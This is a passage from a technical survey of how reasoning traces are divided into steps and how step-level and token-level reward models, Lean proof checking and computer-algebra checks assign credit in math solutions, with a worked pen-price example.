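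*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model to make a similar decision. A simple rule first splits the text at line breaks and sentence ends. The model then reads the text and decides at each split whether to insert a step marker. Each decision takes only one token, and the model can't change the solution's words because it never generates them. Because sentence ends count as possible boundaries, this method could divide a long paragraph that Tam and colleagues' classifier would leave whole.

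Aichberger and colleagues use the steps to repair failed solutions. Their method picks a step where the model seemed uncertain, replaces it with a different approach and has the model continue from there. It scores step $k$ by adding up how surprising its tokens were to the model, then dividing by the step's position so that early steps get priority:

$$u_k = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{y_i \in s_k} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

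The step boundaries affect which step the method picks. Suppose the sums for the first three lines of the pens solution are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. If each line is its own step, the scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the method starts with line 1, which is correct. If lines 2 and 3 form one step, that step scores 0.65, so the method starts there and replaces the part with the mistake. In the paper's tests on problems where some attempts worked and others failed, this way of choosing steps took about four attempts on average to reach a successful repair, compared with nearly seven for random choice.

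### Having a strong model divide the text afterwards

Another option is to give a strong model the finished solution and have it return the steps. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a prompt that describes this as cutting a string into pieces. Every character of the trace must go into exactly one piece, and the pieces must join up to give the exact original. The prompt emphasises this requirement, which suggests that a model can easily start summarising the text instead of dividing it.

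Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, considered this approach for a system in which several models look for mistakes in long reasoning traces. They rejected it because a strong model may divide the same trace differently each time and may alter the text. They give no figures for either, so it is hard to know how serious the problems are. Altered text is easier to deal with, since a program can compare the output with the original, as StepWiser's does.

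Unstable boundaries are harder to detect, because two different divisions can both reproduce the text. They would matter most when two people or models need to refer to the same step. If one run puts the pens solution's wrong subtraction in step 2 and another puts it in step 3, two verifiers could find the same mistake and seem to disagree. StepWiser partly avoids this because the policy writes each solution and its boundaries together, so each solution has only one division. But the policy might still divide two very similar solutions differently.

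*Reasoning Jury* calls for a dedicated segmentation model but, without one, uses a simple rule that starts a new step at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Without any training, this rule fixes StepWiser's own example by keeping "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" with its equation, because the introduction ends with a colon. But the rule depends on punctuation, so the pens solution, which has no full stops, would be one step however many blank lines it contained.

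Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, also used a rule to divide reasoning into steps. They cut at words such as "Therefore" and "However", merged pieces shorter than 100 characters, and compared the result with GPT-5 Mini's division of the same traces. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answering science questions, the two agreed 91.5% of the time, which raises doubts about paying for a strong model, at least on this material. If GPT-5 Mini's boundaries also vary from run to run, some of the remaining disagreement may come from that inconsistency. Measuring how much would require a second GPT-5 Mini run.

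## Token-level reward models: a score for every token

A reward model that scores every token needs no rule for where steps end. Such models are older than PRMs. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and trained verifiers to judge solutions to its problems. They had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled each solution by its final answer alone. One verifier made a single prediction at the end of each solution, while another made a prediction after every token.

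In the token-level version, every token of a solution has the same label. All 21 tokens of the pens solution would count as incorrect, including the five in "12 × 3 = 36". Cobbe and colleagues describe predicting the label at every token as harder and noisier than judging a complete solution, and the token-level verifier learned more slowly at first. But it eventually chose better solutions, and it was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier was overfitting. The researchers suggest that predicting throughout a solution encourages a verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers.

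A verifier can give different scores to tokens with the same label, because many solutions start alike. Suppose 100 solutions to the pens problem begin with "12 × 3 = 36" and 85 of them reach the correct answer, £23. That opening then appears in the training data with the label "correct" 85 times and "incorrect" 15 times, so the verifier's best prediction is 0.85. This is the policy's chance of success from that point, so a verifier can learn from final answers alone how promising a partial solution is.

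Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, label each token with an estimate of the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. They take all the sampled solutions that have exactly the same text up to a given token, and label the token with the fraction that reach the right answer. This takes no rollouts beyond the original samples. But once a solution's wording differs from all the others, its remaining tokens get a label of 0 or 1, as under the 2021 scheme. With 25 samples per problem, the number used for MATH, that probably happens early in most solutions.

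The averaged labels also change less than they seem to. Suppose $m$ solutions share an opening, their labels are $y_1, \dots, y_m$ with average $\bar{y}$, and the verifier gives the opening a score of $f$. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} (f - y_j)^2 = m(f - \bar{y})^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} (y_j - \bar{y})^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on $f$, so with squared error both kinds of label train the verifier towards the same score. Averaging only makes individual training updates less noisy.

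Even so, the verifier from Lee and colleagues was better at judging partial solutions. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote several candidates for each next step, and a verifier chose which to keep. The model solved 39.3% of MATH problems with their verifier, and 36.8% with either an outcome-trained verifier or a PRM built by the *Math-Shepherd* method. When choosing among 256 complete solutions, their verifier and the PRM performed nearly the same, at 37.4% and 37.3%.

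Lee and colleagues blame the PRM's weakness on its labels, which mark a whole step as incorrect even if only the last few tokens are wrong. In line 3 of the pens solution, for example, "36 − 9 =" is fine and only "25" is false. This argument is weak for a PRM that gives its score at the end of the line, because the line already contains the mistake and should get a low score. The argument is stronger when a developer trains the policy by applying that score to all five tokens.

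### How token rewards add up

Let $V_t$ be the policy's chance of reaching the right answer after its first $t$ tokens, and let a token's reward be the change in that chance:

$$r_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

Adding up the rewards in a step cancels every value except the first and last:

$$\sum_{t=b_{k-1}+1}^{b_k} r_t = V_{b_k} - V_{b_{k-1}}$$

This is a telescoping sum. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a whole solution, where the total is $R - V_0$. The total depends only on the result $R$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and on $V_0$, which is how likely success was at the start.

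Here are some invented values for the pens solution. The policy's chance of success is 0.80 before it writes anything, 0.85 after line 1, 0.90 after line 2, 0.25 after line 3 and 0 at the end. Within line 3, the values might be:

| Token | Chance of success after it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.90 | 0 |
| − | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| 9 | 0.93 | +0.01 |
| = | 0.93 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.25 | −0.68 |

These rewards add up to −0.65, which is the change across the line. The other cuts give different rewards with the same total:

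| Cut | Rewards, in order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Sentence | +0.10, −0.90 | −0.80 |
| Equation | +0.05, −0.60, −0.25 | −0.80 |
| Line | +0.05, +0.05, −0.65, −0.25 | −0.80 |
| Token | 21 rewards, including −0.68 for the false "25" | −0.80 |

Line 4 loses 0.25 although its subtraction is correct, because after line 3 the policy still had a 25% chance of going back to fix the mistake, and line 4 continued without fixing it.

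If $V$ is exact, the cuts decide only where to read it. A finer cut adds detail and can't contradict a coarser one.

In practice, $V$ is estimated from $N$ rollouts at each position, and the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/N}$. For eight rollouts at $V = 0.90$, that is about 0.11, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Shortening the step leaves this noise about the same but usually makes the true change smaller. The minus sign in line 3 raises $V$ by only 0.02, so its measured change would be almost entirely noise. Reducing the standard deviation of that difference to 0.01 would take about 1,600 rollouts both before and after the token. The drop of 0.68 at "25" would be clear with only eight, so token-level estimates can still locate a token that ruins the solution, even if most of the other estimates are useless.

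This is one reason why He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, estimate the value of steps and not of tokens. They also argue that single tokens are rarely complete reasoning operations. Steps are hard enough to measure. Using 128 rollouts per estimate, they found that a step changed the policy's chance of success by +0.032 on average in successful solutions and by −0.021 in failed ones. At a success rate of 50%, the noise in one such measurement would be about 0.06. (The averages mix gains and losses, so many individual steps must have larger effects.)

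Trained verifiers make errors too. On GSM8K, the token-level verifier from Lee and colleagues had a root-mean-square error of about 0.24 to 0.26 relative to values they estimated from 256 samples. Errors at neighbouring tokens are probably similar, so some of the error would cancel when one token's score is subtracted from the next.

When each value has its own estimate, mistakes don't affect the total. An estimate that is too high makes one step look too good and the next look equally too bad. Li and colleagues estimate $V$ in a way that lacks this protection. They compare the probability a model gives each token when it has seen the right answer with the probability it gives otherwise, and use the ratio $\lambda_t$ to update the odds of success:

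$$\log \frac{V_t}{1 - V_t} = \log \frac{V_{t-1}}{1 - V_{t-1}} + \log \lambda_t$$

This method needs only one extra pass through the model and no rollouts. But each estimate builds on the one before, so errors can accumulate. The gap between the sum of the token rewards and $R - V_0$ grew steadily from the shortest quarter of solutions to the longest. Training with these rewards still improved on GRPO and two related methods, by up to 5.2 points on the 2024 AIME.

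### Learning token scores from pairs of solutions

Q-RM, from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, learns from pairs. Each pair has one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, and there are about 45,000 pairs for GSM8K and 95,000 for MATH. The model gives each token a score $Z$ and learns to give the right solution a higher average:

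$$P(\text{right beats wrong}) = \sigma\left(\beta\left(\bar{Z}_{\text{right}} - \bar{Z}_{\text{wrong}}\right) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, and Chen and colleagues set the constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.2 and 2. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, $Z$ ranks the possible next tokens as a Q-function would, by the reward expected after choosing each one.

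No label in this data identifies the token at fault. Some of that information comes from the order of processing. The model processes tokens from left to right, so two solutions with the same opening get the same scores until they diverge. If a correct pens solution differs from the wrong one only from "27" onwards, the first 15 tokens get the same scores in both, and only the later tokens can separate them. But the pairs came from nine models, so long shared openings are probably rare, and Q-RM must learn mostly from patterns across many pairs.

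In one GSM8K example, it gave a correct "0.05" a high score and penalised a wrong "$135". An earlier method, DPO-RM, derives token rewards from a language model's own probabilities. It gave large rewards to the line breaks in both the right and the wrong solution and overlooked important numbers.

Chen and colleagues used these rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The reward models had 70 billion parameters and were all trained on the same pairs. The table shows accuracy with one attempt per problem.

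| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 63.1 | 27.6 |
| Outcome | 66.3 | 27.2 |
| DPO-RM | 68.7 | 27.4 |
| Q-RM | 72.2 | 33.0 |

Q-RM was worse than the outcome reward model at telling which of two complete GSM8K solutions was correct. It did better only in training, where the policy needed about a twelfth as many samples to reach the accuracy it got with outcome rewards.

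On MATH, the policy peaked at 31.6% with Q-RM and 28.2% with a step-level PRM, and it learned about eleven times faster with Q-RM. This is weak evidence that token-level rewards work better than step-level ones, because the two reward models also had different training data. The PRM learned from PRM800K and Q-RM from the new pairs, which differ in both their solutions and the kind of label.

### Spreading a PRM's score over its tokens

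Process-to-Token, the method in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, keeps an existing PRM and its step boundaries. It measures each token's influence as the change in the PRM's score when a null token takes its place. The null token is the padding token, which almost never appears in reasoning. Testing every token this way would need one PRM run per token, so the method uses an approximation:

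$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ inside the PRM, $e_\varnothing$ is the vector for the null token, and $\nabla_{e_i} R$ is the slope of the PRM's score at $e_i$. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all tokens. Slopes predict the effect of small changes well, but removing a token may not be a small change, so the estimates can be rough.

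If the PRM gives a step a reward of $R_s$, each token in it then receives

$$r_i = R_s (1 + \eta w_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

where the sum covers the tokens in the step and $\eta$ is 0.5. Suppose line 3 of the pens solution gets −1, with 60% of the influence in "25" and 10% in each of the other four tokens. The false number gets −1.3 and each of the others gets −1.05, so the correct tokens receive nearly the same penalty as the mistake. This is deliberate, since a large shared reward limits the damage from rough influence estimates.

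The five rewards add up to −5.5, not −1. The even division in *PAMT* preserves the step's total, but this formula gives longer steps a larger total reward, so moving a step boundary changes the overall reward.

The reported gains are surprisingly large given how little the tokens' rewards differ. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, average accuracy on seven maths tests was 48.0% with GRPO alone. Adding each step's reward equally to all its tokens raised it to 50.6%, and Process-to-Token raised it to 53.8%. More than half the improvement therefore came from giving different rewards to tokens within the same step.

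Other results make it less clear that the method penalizes the right tokens. The formula uses only the size of a token's influence, not its direction, so a token that improved the score of a bad step gets an extra penalty. Yet taking direction into account lowered accuracy to 52.6%. The choice of null token had an even larger effect. With a marker that ends the assistant's turn instead of the padding token, accuracy was 50.3%, slightly below the result when all tokens in a step were treated the same.

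*BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also gives every token a reward, but derives it from scores for whole steps or lines, so the rewards are no more precise than those scores. For maths, Claude Sonnet 4 marks each step −1, 0 or +1, and every token in the step gets that mark. For web-page code, a penalty on a faulty line also applies, more weakly, to lines up to three away.

The number of steps still affects the rewards in BoT-GRPO. A step's mark changes the reward of each token in it by 0.5 divided by the number of steps, while a correct final answer adds 3. Each token in line 3 of the pens solution would get −0.125 from its mark, but only −0.025 if the policy had divided the same work into twenty steps. Yang and colleagues keep these local rewards small because they don't assume that a step's mark is its true credit. They report AIME gains of up to 8.1 points over GRPO in half as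 many training steps, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

### Training every token to predict the final score

Reward models trained on pairs of responses usually get a training signal only at the last token, which leaves their scores at earlier tokens meaningless. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model picked the better of two complete responses 92.6% of the time. When its scores halfway through the responses were used instead, it was right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing.

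The paper's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two penalties to the usual loss. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score, they are

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K} (r_k - r_K)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k} (r_{k-1} - r_k)^2$$

The lookahead penalty pulls every score towards the final one, and the smoothness penalty keeps neighbouring scores close. Training treats the later score in each bracket as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. The model scores each token without access to the rest of the response, so the best it can do is predict the average final score given the text so far. This prediction plays the same role as $V$, but it is on the reward model's own scale rather than a probability.

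With both penalties, accuracy halfway through rose to 84.7%, and accuracy at the end was 92.5%. Each token's contribution is the change in score at that token, and by the telescoping identity the contributions add up to the final score. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

The smoothness penalty assumes that most tokens are filler. If it is too strong, it also makes it harder for the model to detect the tokens that matter. When smoothness was the only added penalty, its strongest setting reduced accuracy on complete responses to 87.3%.

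A token-level reward model trained on maths solutions, with only final answers as labels, scored 44.9 on ProcessBench. Qwen's PRM with step labels scored 78.3, but it has nine times as many parameters. The token-level model scored below the PRM trained on PRM800K but above the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. Token scores learned from outcomes can therefore locate some errors, but human step labels seem to help a lot.

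In reinforcement learning, the main benefit was that training took less memory and time. PPO normally trains a separate model to estimate values, but a temporally coherent reward model can also do that job. Using one frozen model for both reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A related setup, which trained a small add-on to the reward model, produced a policy about as good as the standard method's. These experiments didn't use the change in score at each token as a reward. The paper warns that such rewards may be too noisy and suggests adding them up over sentences or steps.

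### Tokens that are neither true nor false

None of these methods uses human labels for individual tokens. The pens solution would need 21 labels instead of four, and *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* rules out human labelling at this scale as too expensive. People have marked irrelevant or incorrect passages for reward models, but a passage is closer to a step than to a token.

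More money wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an annotator can check whether "36 − 9 = 25" is true but not whether "=" is. Even a token that clearly causes a mistake may not be false. If the policy had written "36 + 9 = 45" when it needed to subtract, the plus sign would be the wrong choice, although the equation is correct.

A chance of success is easier to define, because it is a property of all the text so far. After "36 − 9 =", the policy has some chance of reaching £23. An annotator can't work out that chance by checking the arithmetic, because it depends on how often this policy makes the slip and how often it recovers. Token scores therefore have to come from outcomes or from another model.

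Token-level reward models are most useful when a decision has to be made before a step ends. *AdaptiveStep*'s guided decoding, for example, uses its PRM to choose between tokens in the middle of a sentence. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply token scores to long reasoning traces, where they consider steps difficult to define. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million traces and used it to guide a small DeepSeek model as it wrote. With 64 generations per problem and a weighted vote, the DeepSeek model averaged 45.7% on four competition exams, level with OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting. The search still scores text in blocks, so its designers had to choose a block length.

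## Lean tactics and checked deductions: steps defined by logic

In a formal proof, the grammar of the language determines where each step ends. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. At every point in a Lean proof, the proof state lists the known facts and the goals still to prove. A tactic is a command that changes this state, for instance by adding a fact or by replacing a goal with simpler ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

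Here is the pens problem as a Lean theorem with a correct proof:

```lean
theorem pens (total discount price answer : Int)
    (h1 : total = 12 * 3) (h2 : 4 * discount = total)
    (h3 : price = total - discount) (h4 : answer = 50 - price) :
    answer = 23 := by
  have a : total = 36 := by omega
  have b : discount = 9 := by omega
  have c : price = 27 := by omega
  omega
```

The facts `h1` to `h4` come from the problem. For example, `h2` makes the discount a quarter of the total. The last four lines are the proof. `have` states a new fact and proves it, and `omega` is an automatic procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic.

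| Line of the proof | Fact added | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | total = 36 | answer = 23 |
| 2 | discount = 9 | answer = 23 |
| 3 | price = 27 | answer = 23 |
| 4 | None | None, so the proof is complete |

Lean checks each of these changes without annotators or rollouts. If the policy had written `price = 25` in the third line, `omega` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error there.

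The result for the fourth line is less useful. After an error like this, Lean continues as if the false fact had been proved. The price would then be both 25 and 27, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the last `omega` would succeed.

### Exact boundaries at any size

Lean's grammar determines where a tactic begins and ends, but not how much reasoning it contains. `omega` can prove the pens theorem directly from `h1` to `h4`, so the whole solution could be one step. Lean would also accept a longer proof that replaces each `omega` with a series of small tactics, each applying one rule of arithmetic. Tactics can also contain other tactics. The four-line proof has seven tactics because each of its three `have` lines contains an `omega`.

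A tactic can also be valid but useless. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, a problem that asks for every function on the integers satisfying f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The paper's model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called `omega`. Lean accepted the substitutions because they were correct, but the proof failed because `omega` can't reason about an unknown function. Only the last tactic had an error, although the whole plan could not have worked.

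### Training a prover on tactic feedback

Kim and Yun used the results of Lean's checks to train two 7-billion-parameter models that write Lean proofs. Each model wrote four proofs per theorem. If a proof succeeded, every tactic in it got a reward of 1. If it failed, tactics before the first error got −0.05 and the rest got −0.1. Every tactic after the first error counts as wrong because some succeed only by relying on an earlier false claim.

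From each reward, the researchers subtracted the share of the four proofs that succeeded. They added the result to the training signal at the first token of the tactic, on top of the usual GRPO signal for the whole proof. If one proof in four succeeded, the tactic signals would be:

| Tactic | Signal |
|---|---|
| In the successful proof | +0.75 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.30 |
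| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.35 |

Most of this signal reflects whether the whole proof succeeded. Within a failed proof, the signals for a sound tactic and a broken one differ by only 0.05, and training discourages both tactics.

The results for STP-Lean, one of the provers, fit this interpretation. The table shows the percentage of theorems proved in at least one of 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains mostly competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

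| Further training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| Whole-proof rewards only (GRPO) | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7 | 18.1 |
| Both, with −0.05 before the first error | 59.2 | 19.0 |

On MiniF2F, tactic rewards raised GRPO's score by 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 problems. More than half of that gain remained when the rewards no longer distinguished sound tactics from broken ones. On ProofNet, there was no gain at 64 attempts, though at 32 the full method scored 18.6%, compared with 17.4% for GRPO.

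The signal's placement within a tactic mattered about as much. The MiniF2F score was 59.2% with the signal on the first token, 57.8% with it on every token, and 57.5% with it on the last token. Kim and Yun point out that the first token is the tactic's name, such as `have` or `intro`, which determines what kind of move follows.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried rewarding progress as well as validity. One reward compared the number of goals before and after each tactic, and another weighted tactics by how much work they automate. Both worked slightly worse than rewarding only whether the whole proof succeeded, while a reward based on the number of tactics helped slightly. The number of goals is a crude measure of progress, because splitting a hard goal into two easy ones increases it.

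### Safe: translating each step into Lean

Most models write their solutions in ordinary language, so they must be translated before Lean can check them. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translates one step at a time. A language model first divides the solution into steps, following examples from PRM800K. If its output is unusable, a rule splits the text at full stops and line breaks, which can cut a decimal number in two.

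GPT-4o then writes a Lean theorem for each step, using earlier results as assumptions and the step's claim as the goal. For line 3 of the pens solution, the assumptions would be a total of 36 and a discount of 9, and the goal would be a price of 25. An automatic prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. Each step ends in one of four states:

1. The step needs no check.
2. The translation failed.
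3. The prover found a proof.
4. The prover found no proof.

A step in the fourth state isn't necessarily wrong, because the translation could be faulty, or the theorem could be true but too hard for the prover. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a very small neural network to turn the sequence of states into a score for the solution, and combined that score with one from an ordinary PRM. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems when each method chose from five solutions. The last column is the best result from combining two ordinary reward models.

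| Policy | *Math-Shepherd* PRM | Lean states alone | Safe (Lean states and PRM) | Two ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.7 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 49.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 50.1 |

The Lean states contain no text from the solution, so it is impressive that their scores come so close to a PRM's. Combining the two gave the best score in 11 of 12 tests across this and two other datasets. But combining any two scorers tends to help, so the fairer comparison is with the last column, where Safe's advantage is 0.4 to 2.3 points.

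Most of the steps that went unproved dropped out during translation into Lean. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, which is 71%, although the paper gives 72.2%. The other 29% either needed no check or could not be translated. The prover then proved 81.2% of the valid statements, so 57% of all steps ended with a proof.

Some of those proofs are for the wrong claim. GPT-4o-mini compared the statements with the original steps and rated 18.6% of them a poor match. A proof was also only weak evidence about the final answer. Steps with a proof came from solutions that reached the right answer 56.7% of the time, against 40.4% for steps where the prover failed. (Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps.)

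Safe needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM. Liu and colleagues concede that for Llama 3, the weakest policy, sampling more solutions and scoring them with a less demanding reward model may be the better use of computation.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have a model write each sentence of a proof together with the Lean tactic that carries it out, so no translation is needed afterwards. The model doesn't receive Lean's response, so it can't repair its mistakes before they become training data. If Lean rejects a tactic, the sentence paired with it may contain the first error.

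Lean can also reject a tactic when the mathematics is fine, for instance because the code applies an equation in the wrong direction. Its verdict on the code is then correct, but the error label on the corresponding sentence is wrong. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 47 proofs with error labels and found nothing wrong in 20 of them. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that came mostly from the Lean code. Even in the two largest categories they kept, the reviewer had judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound.

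### Steps with named premises

A less formal approach keeps ordinary language but requires each step to cite the facts it relies on. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a format for this called Natural Program. The model first numbers the facts in the question, then writes numbered steps with labels such as "by #1 #2". A verifier receives only the step and the facts cited in that step.

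Natural Program made verification more accurate. When ChatGPT judged whole solutions in one pass, it accepted 97% of the sound ones but rejected only 7% of the faulty ones, for an average of 52%. With Natural Program, it accepted 85% of the sound solutions and rejected 54% of the faulty ones, for an average of 69%. Giving the verifier all the earlier steps instead of only the cited ones lowered the average to 57%, so most of the gain came from leaving out irrelevant text.

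Filtering out solutions that failed the check slightly lowered the accuracy of final answers, partly because it removed solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. In one, the model correctly calculated April's rainfall from March's but cited only the difference between the months, not March's figure.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) adds these links to existing solutions. It defines a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to check the step, but is no longer enough if any member is removed.

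With premises, a verifier can separate a new error from an inherited one. The question itself is always available, so the table lists only earlier lines of the pens solution:

| Line | Premises | Does the line follow from them? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 | None | Yes | Correct |
| 25% of 36 is 9 | Line 1 | Yes | Correct |
| 36 − 9 = 25 | Lines 1 and 2 | No | New error |
| 50 − 25 = 25 | Line 3 | Yes | Inherited error |

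Line 4 uses the £50 from the question and the price from line 3. It doesn't use lines 1 and 2 directly, so they are not among its premises. Mukherjee and colleagues call an inherited error like this an "accumulation error". ProcessBench leaves such steps unlabelled.

The links also allow a step that comes after a mistake but doesn't depend on it to count as correct, such as a second bullet point based on a different reading of the discount. This depends on the step boundaries, though. If lines 3 and 4 formed one step, the new error and the inherited one would share a label.

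Finding a step's premises was fairly easy. When asked for all of them at once, GPT-4o found 94% on GSM8K. Asking about each pair of steps separately took more calls and gave worse results overall, because the models also marked indirect links as premises.

Models then labeled each step as correct, a new error or an inherited error. With premises, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 60.2% to 54.9% on MATH.

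Much of the improvement was in inherited errors. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o identified 13% of inherited errors from the full text and 45% with premises. Its detection of new errors improved less, from 48% to 55%. The gain on inherited errors is partly due to a difference in labelling. With the full text, GPT-4o had to recognise these errors itself, while with premises a program labelled any valid step linked to a faulty one as an inherited error.

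### Equations checked by computer algebra

For calculations, a step can be one equation, which a computer algebra system can check. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) extracts mathematical claims from the text while the model is still writing and sends them to SymPy, a free program of this kind. SymPy compares the values of the two sides, first substituting sample numbers for any unknowns.

A claim can hold, fail, be impossible to evaluate or take too long to check, and only a failed claim interrupts the model. A claim that holds has passed a numerical test but hasn't been proved. In the pens solution, the method would catch 36 − 9 = 25 immediately. It would pass 50 − 25 = 25, because it checks each equation by itself and ignores errors in earlier steps.

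*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) turns a solution into a series of claims, each listed with the premises it should follow from. A language model judges each claim with help from SymPy and Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

For science problems, *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) has the model write each step as an operation with inputs, outputs and units. A program repeats the operation and checks the numbers and units, so it would reject a step that gave an energy in metres. A neural model assesses whether the operation was the right one.

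A reliable checker doesn't make up for badly chosen steps. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested a system that split a problem into parts, solved each part, checked it with SymPy and combined the results. The checker passed all 42 of its own tests. But in three runs on 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13, while the same kind of language model on its own solved all 20 every time. The paper attributes the variation mainly to how the model split the problems. The test was small, and it was easy enough for the plain model that the checks could not have improved on its score.

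### Actions in a plan

Planning problems also have steps with exact boundaries, and a program can check whether a step makes progress. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) uses puzzles written in PDDL, a formal language that defines the possible actions and what each one changes. Each action is a step. A planning program finds the shortest solution from any position, so the researchers can score each action on five levels. The examples here are from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

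| Kind of action | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Pushing a box through a wall | 0 |
| Dead end | Pushing a box into a corner it can't leave | 0.25 |
| Needs backtracking | Walking away from the box and having to return | 0.5 |
| Valid but not optimal | Taking a longer route | 0.75 |
| Optimal | Making a move on a shortest solution | 1 |

Lean accepts a valid substitution whether or not it helps the proof, but this scale gives only 0.25 to a legal move that leads to a dead end. The scale is possible because the puzzles are small enough for a program to find the best solution, which it generally can't do for an olympiad problem.

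Pisano and Navigli scored about 985,000 actions from 14,714 problems and used templates to turn the actions into sentences. They then trained PRMs on existing maths data with and without these new steps. The table shows the PRMs' scores on ProcessBench and their average scores on the non-mathematical subjects of MR-Ben, where the task is also to find the first error.

| PRM and original data | ProcessBench | With planning data | MR-Ben | With planning data |
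|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, *Math-Shepherd* | 30.4 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Llama 8B, PRM800K | 46.9 | 49.3 | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen's own 7B PRM | 73.5 | 73.6 | 28.2 | 31.8 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 13.4% on ProcessBench, or about 4.6 points. Most of this gain comes from the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s noisy rollout labels. The gains outside mathematics are larger and more consistent. Some of the improvement may come from having more training data, since the planning problems added about 800,000 labelled steps and the paper doesn't compare them with an equal amount of other training data.

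### Steps that aren't deductions

Informal solutions also contain plans, guesses and choices of method, which don't follow from earlier steps. In the pens problem, a policy might write "Let's find the total first". It could instead take 25% off the price of one pen, giving £2.25, and then multiply by 12. Both methods give £27, and neither choice is true or false.

Checking the deduction also doesn't check whether the question was interpreted correctly. If a translator read "25% off" as "25% of the price", Lean would still prove that the change is £41. Ling and colleagues found a case in which a question asked how many pennies Melanie had, and ChatGPT converted ten quarters into 250 pennies. The calculation was right, but the question was about penny coins, and the verifier didn't detect the misreading.

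Steps too ambiguous to judge may be rare in finished proofs. For *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed 137 natural-language proofs that people had produced with a Lean-based system. They marked 1,038 steps correct, 117 wrong and 4 too ambiguous to judge.

Working meant to find an answer can include steps that Lean can't check. In one PRM800K example that Liu and colleagues use, the task is to find a whole number k that satisfies a condition. The solution includes the step "I can try some values of k", then rules out 0, 1, 2 and 3 before finding that 4 works. Lean can check each rejection but not the decision to try values one by one, even though that decision led to the answer.

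## Long reasoning traces: cutting them into sentences, thoughts and episodes

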